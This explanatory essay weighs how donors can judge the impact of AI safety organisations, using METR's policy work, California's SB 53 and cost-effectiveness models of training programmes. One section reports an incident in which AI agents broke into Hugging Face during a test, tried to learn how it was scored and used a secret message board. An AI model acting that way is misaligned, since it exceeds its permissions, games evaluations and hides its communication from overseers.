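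Britain applies a related method to whole universities. Since 2014, the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine how much public research money each university receives, has included impact case studies. In a few pages, a department describes a piece of research, explains what changed outside academia, and lists people or documents that can confirm it. Panels of academics and research users from outside academia grade each case for reach (how widely the effect spread) and significance (how much difference it made). The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", without which the effect would have been absent or much smaller.

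Donors could borrow the format, particularly the list of people who can confirm the claim. But universities submit only their best cases, so readers can learn little from them about the average paper. Departments also write their own accounts and have money at stake, so they have little reason to spend time on other explanations. An evaluation of the 2014 exercise put the typical cost of preparing one case study at about £7,500, which would be a lot for a small donor but very little for a foundation considering a $10 million grant.

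### METR and developers' safety policies

In 2023, METR helped start the practice of developers publishing safety policies. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon came a year and a half after the original policies, so it cannot have shaped them, though people often credit the two together.

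Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, tying stronger safeguards to increasingly dangerous abilities in its models. In the announcement, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired its approach, and thanked it for help with tests of whether a model can act autonomously. This is strong evidence that ARC Evals' work influenced the policy, because Anthropic named the idea, its source and the result, and customers had not been asking for such a policy. Publication dates alone might suggest that ARC Evals copied Anthropic, since it published its own explanation of such policies a week later.

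The spread to other companies has more possible causes. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By then the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and at a summit in Seoul 16 companies promised to write them. Competition with Anthropic may also have contributed. The policies share a structure with METR's proposal, so a moderate grade is fair, but METR would share the credit with the governments.

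The next question is whether having a policy changes what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against people stealing the model or using it to make weapons, such as biological ones. The company said it could not rule out that the model needed the level of protection its policy reserved for more dangerous systems. This is moderate evidence that the policy changed the company's behaviour, though Anthropic might have added some of the same protections without a formal policy. Nobody knows whether the protections have prevented an attack. Companies also revise these policies, so an evaluator should check the version in force on the date of each decision.

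OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes METR's time horizon estimate, which was that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. OpenAI therefore used the measurement as evidence, but it judged the model against its own thresholds, so the system card is weak evidence that a longer horizon would have delayed the release. Forecasters have relied on the measure more visibly. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, extended METR's trend to estimate when AI systems would automate programming. A donor who wants governments to have early warning should count this use as an outcome, but then needs to find an official who acted on the warning.

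### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood Research for the investigation. Such a request is unusually clear evidence that somebody wants an organisation's work, but the evaluator still has to ask what the client wanted it for.

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and describes them in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and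 tone, and METR made some changes in response.

Six of the agreement's seven questions closely resemble questions in a proposal METR had published a day earlier for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The timing and content fit the idea that METR's earlier thinking shaped the inquiry, though METR may already have been discussing terms when it published the proposal.

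OpenAI accepted only part of METR's proposal. METR had also wanted to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR also proposed checking whether OpenAI's planned fixes would deal with the causes, and expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The agreement excluded all of this, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI itself investigated how training had caused the behaviour and published its conclusions, but METR did not check them.

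METR's first visit was supposed to be the only one. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied many more records of the agents' actions, raising the total from about 285 to about 1,300. This is strong evidence that METR's questions led to the extra disclosure, which METR says greatly improved the report. The investigators also corrected a common press account that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In its own explanation, published the same day, OpenAI also described the agents as preoccupied with scoring.

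However, METR cannot claim all the credit for that explanation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". That justifies a moderate grade, but the report does not identify the conclusions that changed. OpenAI had its own investigators and had hired CrowdStrike, a security company. It had also described the agents' secret message board at a conference on 5 August, three weeks before the reports came out. Drafts from before and after METR's visits would show what METR added.

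There is much less evidence that the investigation changed OpenAI's safeguards. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger isolation for agents during tests, less internet access, tighter control of its models' weights, and much more computing power for monitoring what models write as they reason. It attributes these changes to the incident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's researchers had already published work on monitoring models' reasoning in March 2025. Since METR had agreed not to assess the planned fixes, only a weak grade is reasonable.

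Both companies later gave METR more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to a promise it made in September and to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement by AI companies to accept outside auditors or evaluators. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so Anthropic had reason to choose it even without the Hugging Face investigation. METR was also investigating incidents involving Anthropic's own models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

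OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connected the programme to the Accord and to its earlier work with outside evaluators, including the Hugging Face investigation. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which brings METR closer to the training questions that the August terms excluded.

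The company's own mention of the investigation supports a moderate grade for the investigation's role in the new programme. Political pressure is a serious rival explanation. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Agreements about access to source code and unreleased models take more than a day to negotiate, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, but OpenAI may have expected legal trouble for months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks nobody was forcing the company to act. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. If he is right, METR gained access to OpenAI, but less than the company had publicly offered.

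The investigation also used few resources by the standards of the field. Three people spent six days on site, a total of 18 working days, and the project also required time for writing and donated computing.

### Who shaped California's SB 53

A statute is harder to trace to particular research because every supporter can claim credit for it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, built on earlier work. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and respect whistleblower protections.

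Researchers contributed to SB 53 by two routes, the older of which began with the safety policies of 2023. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and it named its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If METR helped to create that policy, it also helped to create the model for part of the law, but its share of the credit shrinks at each step. For example, if METR deserves half the credit for the industry's safety policies, and 40% of the credit for the law's requirement to publish a framework belongs to those policies, then METR's share of the credit for that requirement is 20%.

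The newer route is easier to document. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, and reporting of harmful incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, then expanded SB 53 to include similar requirements. When Newsom signed it, his office said the law built on the report. The experts are therefore strongly linked to the law, but they came from universities and a large think tank. To credit a donor-funded safety organisation, an evaluator would have to find out which of its papers the experts relied on, and ask them whether their recommendations would have been different without those papers.

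Advocates kept the subject before the legislature. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which in California means they formally backed the bill and helped to develop and promote it. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, had co-sponsored SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill, but without it he would have had less reason to commission the report. A donor in 2024 might have judged the whole campaign a failure a year too early. The evidence supports at least a moderate grade for the sponsors, and interviews with Wiener's staff could raise it by identifying which clauses the sponsors wrote.

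Companies shaped SB 53 both by supporting it and by opposing its predecessor, SB 1047. Their safety policies gave legislators something workable to require, and Anthropic's endorsement made it harder to argue that compliance was impossible. Industry opposition to SB 1047 helped bring about its veto, which led to a milder second bill. An intermediate version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. To find out who got that clause removed, an evaluator would compare the date of its removal with the dates of letters and meetings.

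Developers that already published safety frameworks had to do little more to comply with that part of SB 53, although the law makes it harder for them to stop publishing. California's suit against OpenAI, as the L.A. Times describes it, claims public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state could bring both kinds of claim before SB 53, so crediting the law with the suit would require a claim that depends on the law, or evidence that the state obtained through the law's reporting rules.

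### Whether developers would have done it anyway

Henry, the commenter who doubted that safety papers change anything, would accept some of these links but still deny that they matter, because a company can use and credit a method it was about to invent itself. His objection is strongest for research that also improves the company's product.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of safety research being used. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known early paper on it in June 2017. They were concerned about how to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula, and several of them worked on safety. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and received $30 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so donors paid for some of the work.

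Other evidence supports Henry's view. Computer scientists at the University of Texas had trained simple agents with people's feedback by 2009, for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The method's commercial value also became obvious once language models were good enough. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Any company that saw this result had a reason to copy the method.

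The safety researchers may have brought the method forward by anything from a few months to several years, depending on what others would have done between 2017 and 2022 without them. If nobody else would have tried it on language models before that result appeared, the lead was years. But GPT-3 came out in 2020 and often failed to follow instructions, which gave any company that wanted to sell such a model a reason to look for a fix. A competent team starting then could have used the older research on feedback and might have finished at nearly the same time.

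Interpretability is less obviously commercial. DARPA, the American military's research agency, began funding a programme on explainable AI in 2017, so there was demand for explanations outside the safety movement. But much of that work explained individual decisions, such as why a system had labelled a photograph as a cat. Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic, instead tried to work out the mechanisms inside the model. A company could sell chatbots for years without their research.

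Publication dates can limit how much influence researchers can claim. In September 2023 a small team, several of them independent researchers, published a way to use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate a language model's internal activity into parts that people can recognise. Anthropic published very similar work about three weeks later. Its team must have been well advanced when the September paper came out, so that paper can't have brought Anthropic's results forward by much. But Lee Sharkey, a member of the small team, had posted early results with other colleagues in December 2022, building on an Anthropic paper about the same problem. To claim a larger contribution, the researchers outside Anthropic would need evidence that it changed its plans after reading the December results.

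Anthropic has since used interpretability in its safety checks. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes using it to study whether the model recognised that it was being tested. This is strong evidence that a developer uses this general kind of research, but Anthropic's own staff did much of the research, and donors don't need to pay their salaries.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a real contribution from work that would have happened anyway:

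| Evidence | If developers would have done it anyway | If outside research made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Several companies develop the method at about the same time, and some start before the paper | Companies adopt it only after the paper, and nobody had a similar project |
| Authorship | Product teams with no tie to safety publish it independently | The first papers come from safety researchers, and companies hire them to continue |
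| Developers' statements | Early plans already describe the method | Internal documents credit the paper and describe a change of plan |
| Rivals | Companies without safety researchers adopt it just as fast | Those companies adopt it late or never |
| Commercial value | It attracts customers or cuts costs | It costs money, slows releases or reveals faults |

Developers' public statements need the most caution. A company gains little by admitting that it ignored an idea for two years, and it may thank outsiders because doing so makes its safety work look more independent. Plans and emails written before the paper was published are better evidence, and a lawsuit may eventually force a company to disclose some. Interviews with former employees can help in the meantime.

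Henry's objection is weaker for METR's role in safety policies than for human feedback, because customers do not ask a supplier to promise stricter safeguards for products it has not built yet. It is also weaker for an independent investigation, because OpenAI could investigate its own agents without METR but could not provide an outsider's judgement of whether it had hidden anything important.

### What medical researchers can measure

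Health economists have partly answered similar doubts about medical research. In 2008, *Medical Research: What's it Worth?*, a study by economists at Brunel University, RAND Europe and the Office of Health Economics, compared Britain's spending on research into heart disease and mental illness with patients' health gains.

For heart disease, the economists added up public and charitable spending on research. They listed the treatments that came into use, counted the patients who received them, and used published studies to estimate how much longer or better those patients lived. They valued each additional year of life in good health at £25,000 and subtracted the cost of treatment. Not all of the gains came from British research, so they estimated its share from how often British clinical guidelines cited British studies. They also used the guidelines to help estimate how long research takes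 to reach patients.

The economists estimated an annual return of about 9% from better health alone, and added a less certain 30% for benefits to the wider economy. The study's final chapter, *Our contribution, our conclusions and main reservations, and a research agenda*, gives a best estimate of 17 years for the delay between spending and health gains in heart disease. People often quote this figure as if it applied to all medical research, but the study used 12 years for mental health.

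The delay between research and its benefits greatly affects the estimated rate of return. If £1 of research produces all its benefits after 17 years, a 9% annual return makes them worth 1.09¹⁷, or about £4.33. If the same £4.33 arrived after 12 years, the return would be 13%, and after 40 years it would be under 4%. An Australian study from 2003 compared spending and health gains in the same year and reported a 788% return on heart research. The British economists calculated that a similar method would give 484% for their own data, but refused to treat that number as meaningful. An AI safety organisation that advertises a very large return should have to say when the benefits arrive.

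Some steps have a rough counterpart in AI safety. Funders publish enough about their grants to estimate spending, at least for the largest ones. System cards, safety policies and laws could take the place of clinical guidelines, but they cite research less consistently, so an evaluator would also need interviews. The evaluator could also measure the delay before someone uses the research, which can be short. Anthropic adopted the idea of a safety policy within months, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings within weeks.

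The central step, measuring the health gained, has no equivalent for catastrophic risk. Doctors can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, and count the deaths in each group. Nobody can compare many worlds with and without a safety policy, and a world that has not suffered an AI catastrophe looks the same whether the policy prevented one or the danger was small. Evaluators therefore have no measured benefit to value in pounds, divide among the people responsible, or compare with the cost of the safeguards. The economists could also observe the whole delay between spending and longer lives, whereas an evaluator of AI safety research can observe only the delay until a developer or government changes its behaviour.

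Smaller harms may become easier to count. According to ITPro, California's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. If developers reported such incidents in a standard way, researchers could compare similar agents with and without a given safeguard and estimate how many incidents it prevents. They would have to adjust for how much the agents were used and how closely each company monitored them, since closer monitoring raises the count. Even then, a safeguard that stops small break-ins might fail against a much more capable system.

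## Comparing organisations by research years, trained researchers and viewer minutes

Nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI safety organisation has prevented, so some evaluators estimate intermediate results, such as how many years of safety research a donation adds, how many people it turns into researchers, or how many minutes people spend watching videos about AI risk. A donor can then compare two training courses without deciding how likely AI is to kill everyone. These estimates are also easier to check, since an evaluator can find out within a few years whether a course's students went into AI safety.

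These units leave out a lot. For example, a lobbyist who gets a bill through Congress adds no research years. Evaluators who use them also assume that more research means less danger, which Henry doubted. To compare a course with malaria nets, they would still have to estimate how much risk each research year removes.

### The quality-adjusted research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned a model to help it choose between field-building programmes, and published the code. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to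 fool them). Work in later years counts for less, partly because the modellers value early research more and partly because the researcher may have left AI by then.

The modellers count an hour of a professor's work as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a PhD student's work as a tenth of a scientist's hour. They treat research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers in a model) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research on stopping AI systems from seeking power as 100 times as relevant as robustness research. With these weights, an hour from a professor who studies power-seeking counts as much as 10,000 hours from engineers who study adversarial robustness.

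To get a participant's total, the modellers multiply the weights and add up the result over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

*S* is the weight for the type of researcher and *A* the weight for ability. At time *t*, *h* is the share of a working year the person spends on research, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity, *v* is the value of research done at that date, and *k* is the probability that the person still works in AI. The modellers calculate the programme's benefit as this total with the programme minus the total without it.

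Their simplest example is a $200,000 course for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The students graduate in two years and then work until year 60, with no discount for time. If they take the course, they study adversarial robustness, and each produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average. Otherwise they study something irrelevant to safety and produce none. The course therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. If half of the students would have gone into safety anyway, this falls to 29 per $1 million.

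The full model gave these results for some real programmes and for one hypothetical alternative, which is to pay an excellent scientist to study trojans for a year:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
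| One excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The last column is QARYs divided by cost in millions of dollars. For the workshop, 360 divided by 0.11 is 3,273, which rounds to 3,300. For Atlas, 43 divided by 9 is 4.8, but the published figure is 4.7, presumably because the modellers used the unrounded benefit. The workshop therefore looks about 700 times as cost-effective as Atlas.

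Much of this gap comes from the cost per person. The workshop reached established researchers, including many professors, for about $200 each, while Atlas gave teenagers scholarships. The modellers assumed that the workshop had a very small effect on each researcher's choice of topics, and that it lasted for years. An effect this small adds up to a large total across many people, but it is very hard to observe.

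For the social event, the modellers tried to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who ran the code found an average of about 312 guests, which put the event's estimated benefit at nearly half a research year per guest. The reader was surprised and asked whether the modellers knew of a valuable collaboration that began there. Without one, the sensible conclusion is that they assumed too large an effect on each guest.

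The comparison that matters most to a research organisation, between the student group and paying for research directly, also depends on how the model weights ability. The modellers assumed that the excellent scientist had ten times the average ability. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* looked for this figure in the code, could not see where it came from, and asked about it. With average ability, the scientist would produce about 17 QARYs per $1 million, and the student group would look eight times as good as paying for research directly, instead of slightly worse.

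The modellers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and said they had mostly taken them second-hand after a moment's thought, then adjusted them for consistency. They had not discussed the Atlas figures with its main organisers. Atlas taught general reasoning skills, with only some material on AI safety, and the model leaves out any benefits outside AI safety. The 4.7 figure for Atlas is therefore a poor measure of the fellowship as a whole.

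The Center for AI Safety had an interest in the results because it gave out prizes at the workshop that did so well. But it also ran the summer course near the bottom of the table, which it had already closed.

The modellers said that two reasonable people could disagree about the relevance of research topics by enough to change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold. They had estimated how participants' topics changed by asking people who ran such programmes, a method they said was not robust. They recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar non-participants.

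### How much a later year of research is worth

The model treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done today. The modellers argued that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work influences everyone who joins later. They guessed that if mechanistic interpretability had begun a year earlier, it would have had 20% more researchers by 2023. They also considered an annual discount of 30% plausible.

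Students entering their third year of university would finish a PhD about eight years later. If research loses 20% of its value with each year's delay, research done then is worth 0.8⁸ = 0.168 times as much as research done today, so one year of research now equals about six years then. Someone who thinks the best safety research requires more advanced models might instead believe that each year's delay makes research 20% more valuable. On that view, one year of research now equals only 0.23 years of research done eight years later, since 1.2⁸ = 4.3. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of the same student's PhD research.

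Before the modellers adjusted for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI, the workshop looked about 140 times as cost-effective as Atlas. The adjustments reduced the workshop's figure by a factor of 14 and Atlas's by a factor of about 70. Atlas's fell more because high school students take so long to become researchers. The discount rate mattered less in comparisons between student programmes, but the student group still came first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones, because it included PhD students who were already doing research.

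Choosing a discount rate has become harder since 2023. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, many of those undergraduates will finish their PhDs too late, which favours a high rate. But safety researchers in 2023 didn't have models like today's to study, so some of their results may not apply to current systems. The formula also leaves out AI agents, which can now do some of the engineering that the modellers credited to junior researchers.

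### What a new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which teams work on a safety project under a research leader. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess it. Holton and Yagudin, who did the assessment, judged that the camp's largest effect was bringing in researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and tried to estimate the cost per additional researcher.

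Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from the fourth to the sixth camps. Twenty-one had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. After removing people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they were left with eight, or 7.9% of the participants, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. They were 70% confident that the true share was between 5% and 10%.

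Evidence from a survey is less reliable. Four of the 24 people who replied said the camp had been pivotal, which is 17% of respondents but only 1.6% of all 249 past participants if nobody else felt the same way.

The organisers were planning to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. The cost of a new researcher depends on this budget and on the share who changed career:

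| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Cost each on a $60,000 budget | Cost each on a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, if nobody else changed career) | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% (everyone who first published after the camp) | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Holton and Yagudin's headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the middle of this table. AI Safety Camp used it in an appeal for donations without giving the wider range of $6,000 to $60,000. Even the wider range is too narrow, because eight cases among 101 people are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The shares also come from earlier camps, the fourth of which had only 32 participants. A camp that admits three or four times as many people may attract some who are less likely to change career.

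People who apply to such a camp are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have published a paper a year later without it. Publication records can't show whether they would have. Arb's two directors had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication. The report names some of the people behind the numbers, so readers can judge them. Fabien Roger, whom Holton and Yagudin considered typical of the eight, had gone to work at Redwood Research.

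They estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting someone for a year costs $53,000 if they are learning to do safety research and $80,000 if they are already a working researcher. They tentatively preferred creating new researchers, since a government or company may pay for a new person's later work. If the same donor has to pay for that work, the donor has only gained another person to fund. The better choice therefore depends on whether AI safety is short of people or money. Favaloro complained that Coefficient Giving found few excellent projects ready to start, which suggests a shortage of people who can lead research, but the camp mostly produces beginners.

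Readers also tried to express the camp's results in QARYs. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and works for ten years, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. A critic pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's model counts an engineer as only a tenth of a scientist, and that at a 20% discount rate even an infinite career is worth only five years. A revised calculation, which assumed that half of the new researchers became scientists and ignored the rest, gave about 75. A three-year delay before people start work would roughly halve that figure. These changes in assumptions alone take the camp from twice as cost-effective as hiring the excellent scientist to less than a quarter as cost-effective.

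### People who would have joined anyway

MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, objected to a direct comparison with the camp. It said that many of its participants would have entered AI safety anyway, and that its main effect was to make them competent sooner. If so, the right measure is the research time gained. Suppose a $50,000 fellowship lets someone start useful research a year earlier. The donor pays $50,000 for that extra year, less than the $80,000 it costs to fund a working researcher for a year. If the fellowship saves only three months, the donor pays the equivalent of $200,000 per year of research.

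Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who worked on MATS, asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would otherwise have been doing. About 24% said independent safety research without a mentor, and 13% said safety research with one. Others said they would have been working for technology companies (21%) or taking classes (13%). The answers are more credible because MATS asked at the start of the programme, before gratitude for a good experience could influence them. But they cover only that winter, and someone who would have spent it at a software company might have joined a safety organisation the following summer.

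The mentors' time also counts, though it doesn't appear in the budget. Rocket and colleagues found that 74% of the mentors who responded would have spent the time on the same projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said that another participant would slow down their work. If a leading researcher loses a month to supervision, an evaluator should subtract that month from the time the participants gain. Mentors also get help with their research and practice at supervising, which offsets some of the loss.

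Several training programmes can count the same person as a success. One researcher described taking an online course alongside AI Safety Camp, then doing two rounds of MATS before receiving a grant for independent research. If all three programmes count this person, a donor who adds up their reports will count three new researchers instead of one. MATS suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part of the training. A camp organiser rejected the idea because people don't pass through these programmes in a fixed order.

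More recent evidence from MATS has not solved the problem. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and published an unsigned analysis of the 123 replies. In every cohort since the fourth, at least 83% of respondents reported working for an AI safety organisation. Successful alumni are more likely to answer such a survey, and the analysis presents the results as an upper bound. It also contains mistakes. The written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more. It also ranks skills below connections by number of mentions, but the table shows 32 mentions of better skills, 30 of a stronger résumé and 24 of professional connections.

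A comparison with rejected applicants would be better evidence, and MATS already has most of the data. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship. It made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. Suppose that two years from now, 80% of the fellows and 55% of the people on the waiting list are doing safety research. MATS would deserve credit for the difference of 25 percentage points, which is 30 additional researchers, rather than for all 96 fellows in the field. If each fellowship cost $50,000 (an invented figure), MATS would have spent $200,000 per additional researcher, compared with $62,500 per fellow doing safety research.

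That cost is realistic. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, or $39,000 over three months, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff.

The waiting list is not a perfect comparison group, since MATS preferred the people it accepted. But selection was far from precise, because information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants across three earlier cohorts. The weakest fellows and the strongest people on the waiting list were therefore probably quite similar, and an evaluator could compare just those two groups. The evaluator would have to count separately anyone on the list who later received a place.

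### Minutes of video

In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked video channels using another unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. They multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched, then by three weights. The audience weight is 1 for an average person worldwide and higher for someone with more influence or talent. The fidelity weight compares a minute of the video with a minute of Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. The message weight ranges from 1, for what the evaluator wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite. They then divided the result by the cost, including the creator's unpaid time.

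For example, if 100,000 people each watch a third of a 12-minute video, they watch 400,000 minutes in total. An audience weight of 4, a fidelity weight of 0.5 and a message weight of 0.5 multiply to 1, so the video also has 400,000 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. If it cost $2,000 to make, that is 200 per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels typically achieved 150 to 300. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertisements about eight, excluding the cost of making the video.

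These scores depended heavily on data that the evaluators sometimes had to guess. Trazzi's TikTok score rose from 18 to 389 partly because he counted about seven times as many minutes as they had and cut the cost from $24,000 to $8,000. In a later comment he gave a figure of 160 before quality weights, using a longer period and Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000. Abramovitch and Chen had given his TikTok videos an overall weight of 0.1, while Trazzi thought they deserved 1, so the adjusted score would be 16 with their weight or 160 with his.

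Miles also disputed the figures for his own work. Abramovitch had estimated his costs at $1 million, but Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. The ranking also left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, which accounted for most of his viewing time. He calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up. Both cost figures are useful, but a donor deciding whether to pay Miles's future salary should include the value of his time.

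Trazzi's more basic objection was that people can watch a video without acting on it. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), he gave the example of Siliconversations, a channel missing from the original ranking. One of its videos urged viewers to email their political representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. People sent more than 2,000 emails after at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi believed that a more polished video by Rational Animations, also made with ControlAI, had led to far fewer emails despite 1.4 million views. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action, and giving extra credit to original work and neglected kinds of video.

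Counting actions is an improvement, because an email is closer to a change in policy than a minute of viewing. But evaluators would still need to find out whether any representative did something different after receiving one. This measure would also favour videos that ask for something quick. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles, and a single career may matter more than 2,000 emails. Trazzi acknowledged that a career change can take years and many videos, so he suggested comparing introductory clips only with each other, and doing the same for technical interviews.

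Surveys can measure whether viewers change their minds, a step between viewing and action. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, asked people about AI before and after they saw its media work. It reported that on average 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. The group was evaluating its own work, and its estimate of how many people it reached relies on newspaper circulation figures that it admits may be too high. A video channel could still use the same survey method cheaply.

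### When another funder would have paid

All these figures are averages, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. In the Center for AI Safety's model, the workshop would produce an estimated 250 QARYs for $35,000 if its prize money were cut by $75,000. Restoring that $75,000 adds only 110 QARYs, or about 1,470 per $1 million, which is less than half the full workshop's average of 3,300.

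The true value of a donation is lower still if someone else would have paid. Suppose a donor offers the $75,000 for prizes, and there is a 60% chance that a foundation would otherwise have provided it. In that case the donor adds nothing to the workshop but leaves the foundation with $75,000 to spend elsewhere. If the foundation uses the money to hire the excellent scientist at 170 QARYs per $1 million, the donation's expected benefit is

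0.40 × 110 + 0.60 × 0.075 × 170 ≈ 52 QARYs,

or about 690 per $1 million. The workshop's average was nearly five times as high. If the foundation had another project as good as the prizes, however, the donor would have lost nothing by replacing its money.

A donor therefore has to ask what the other funder would do with the money it saves. One reader of Holton and Yagudin's assessment made a related point about new researchers who apply for grants. If a funder can afford six projects and a newcomer proposes one better than any of them, the funder drops the weakest of the six. The newcomer's contribution is the difference in value between the new project and the one it replaces.

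A channel with its own income can have a high average score even if it has no use for a donation. Abramovitch estimated that the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he counted only the remaining $250,000 as its cost. If its income had covered everything, its cost would have been zero and its score infinite, even though another donation might not have added any viewers. He acknowledged that his formulas did not quite work for a podcast with income.

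The next dollar can also be worth more than the average. When AI Safety Camp was running out of money, five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but they would get it back unless another $21,000 arrived. If it did, the organisers thought they might be able to run a minimal camp; otherwise they expected to move on to other work. The last $1,000 needed might have saved the whole camp, while $1,000 towards a total that fell short would have achieved nothing. A donor should therefore ask for the smallest budget on which a programme can run, how much of it other people have promised, and what the organisers would cut without the donation.

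## Comparing research with charities that save lives directly

To compare years of research with malaria nets, a donor must estimate how many lives the research saves. The easiest way to start is to work out how much an institute would have to reduce the risk of extinction to match direct aid, and then ask whether a reduction that large is likely.

### The break-even point

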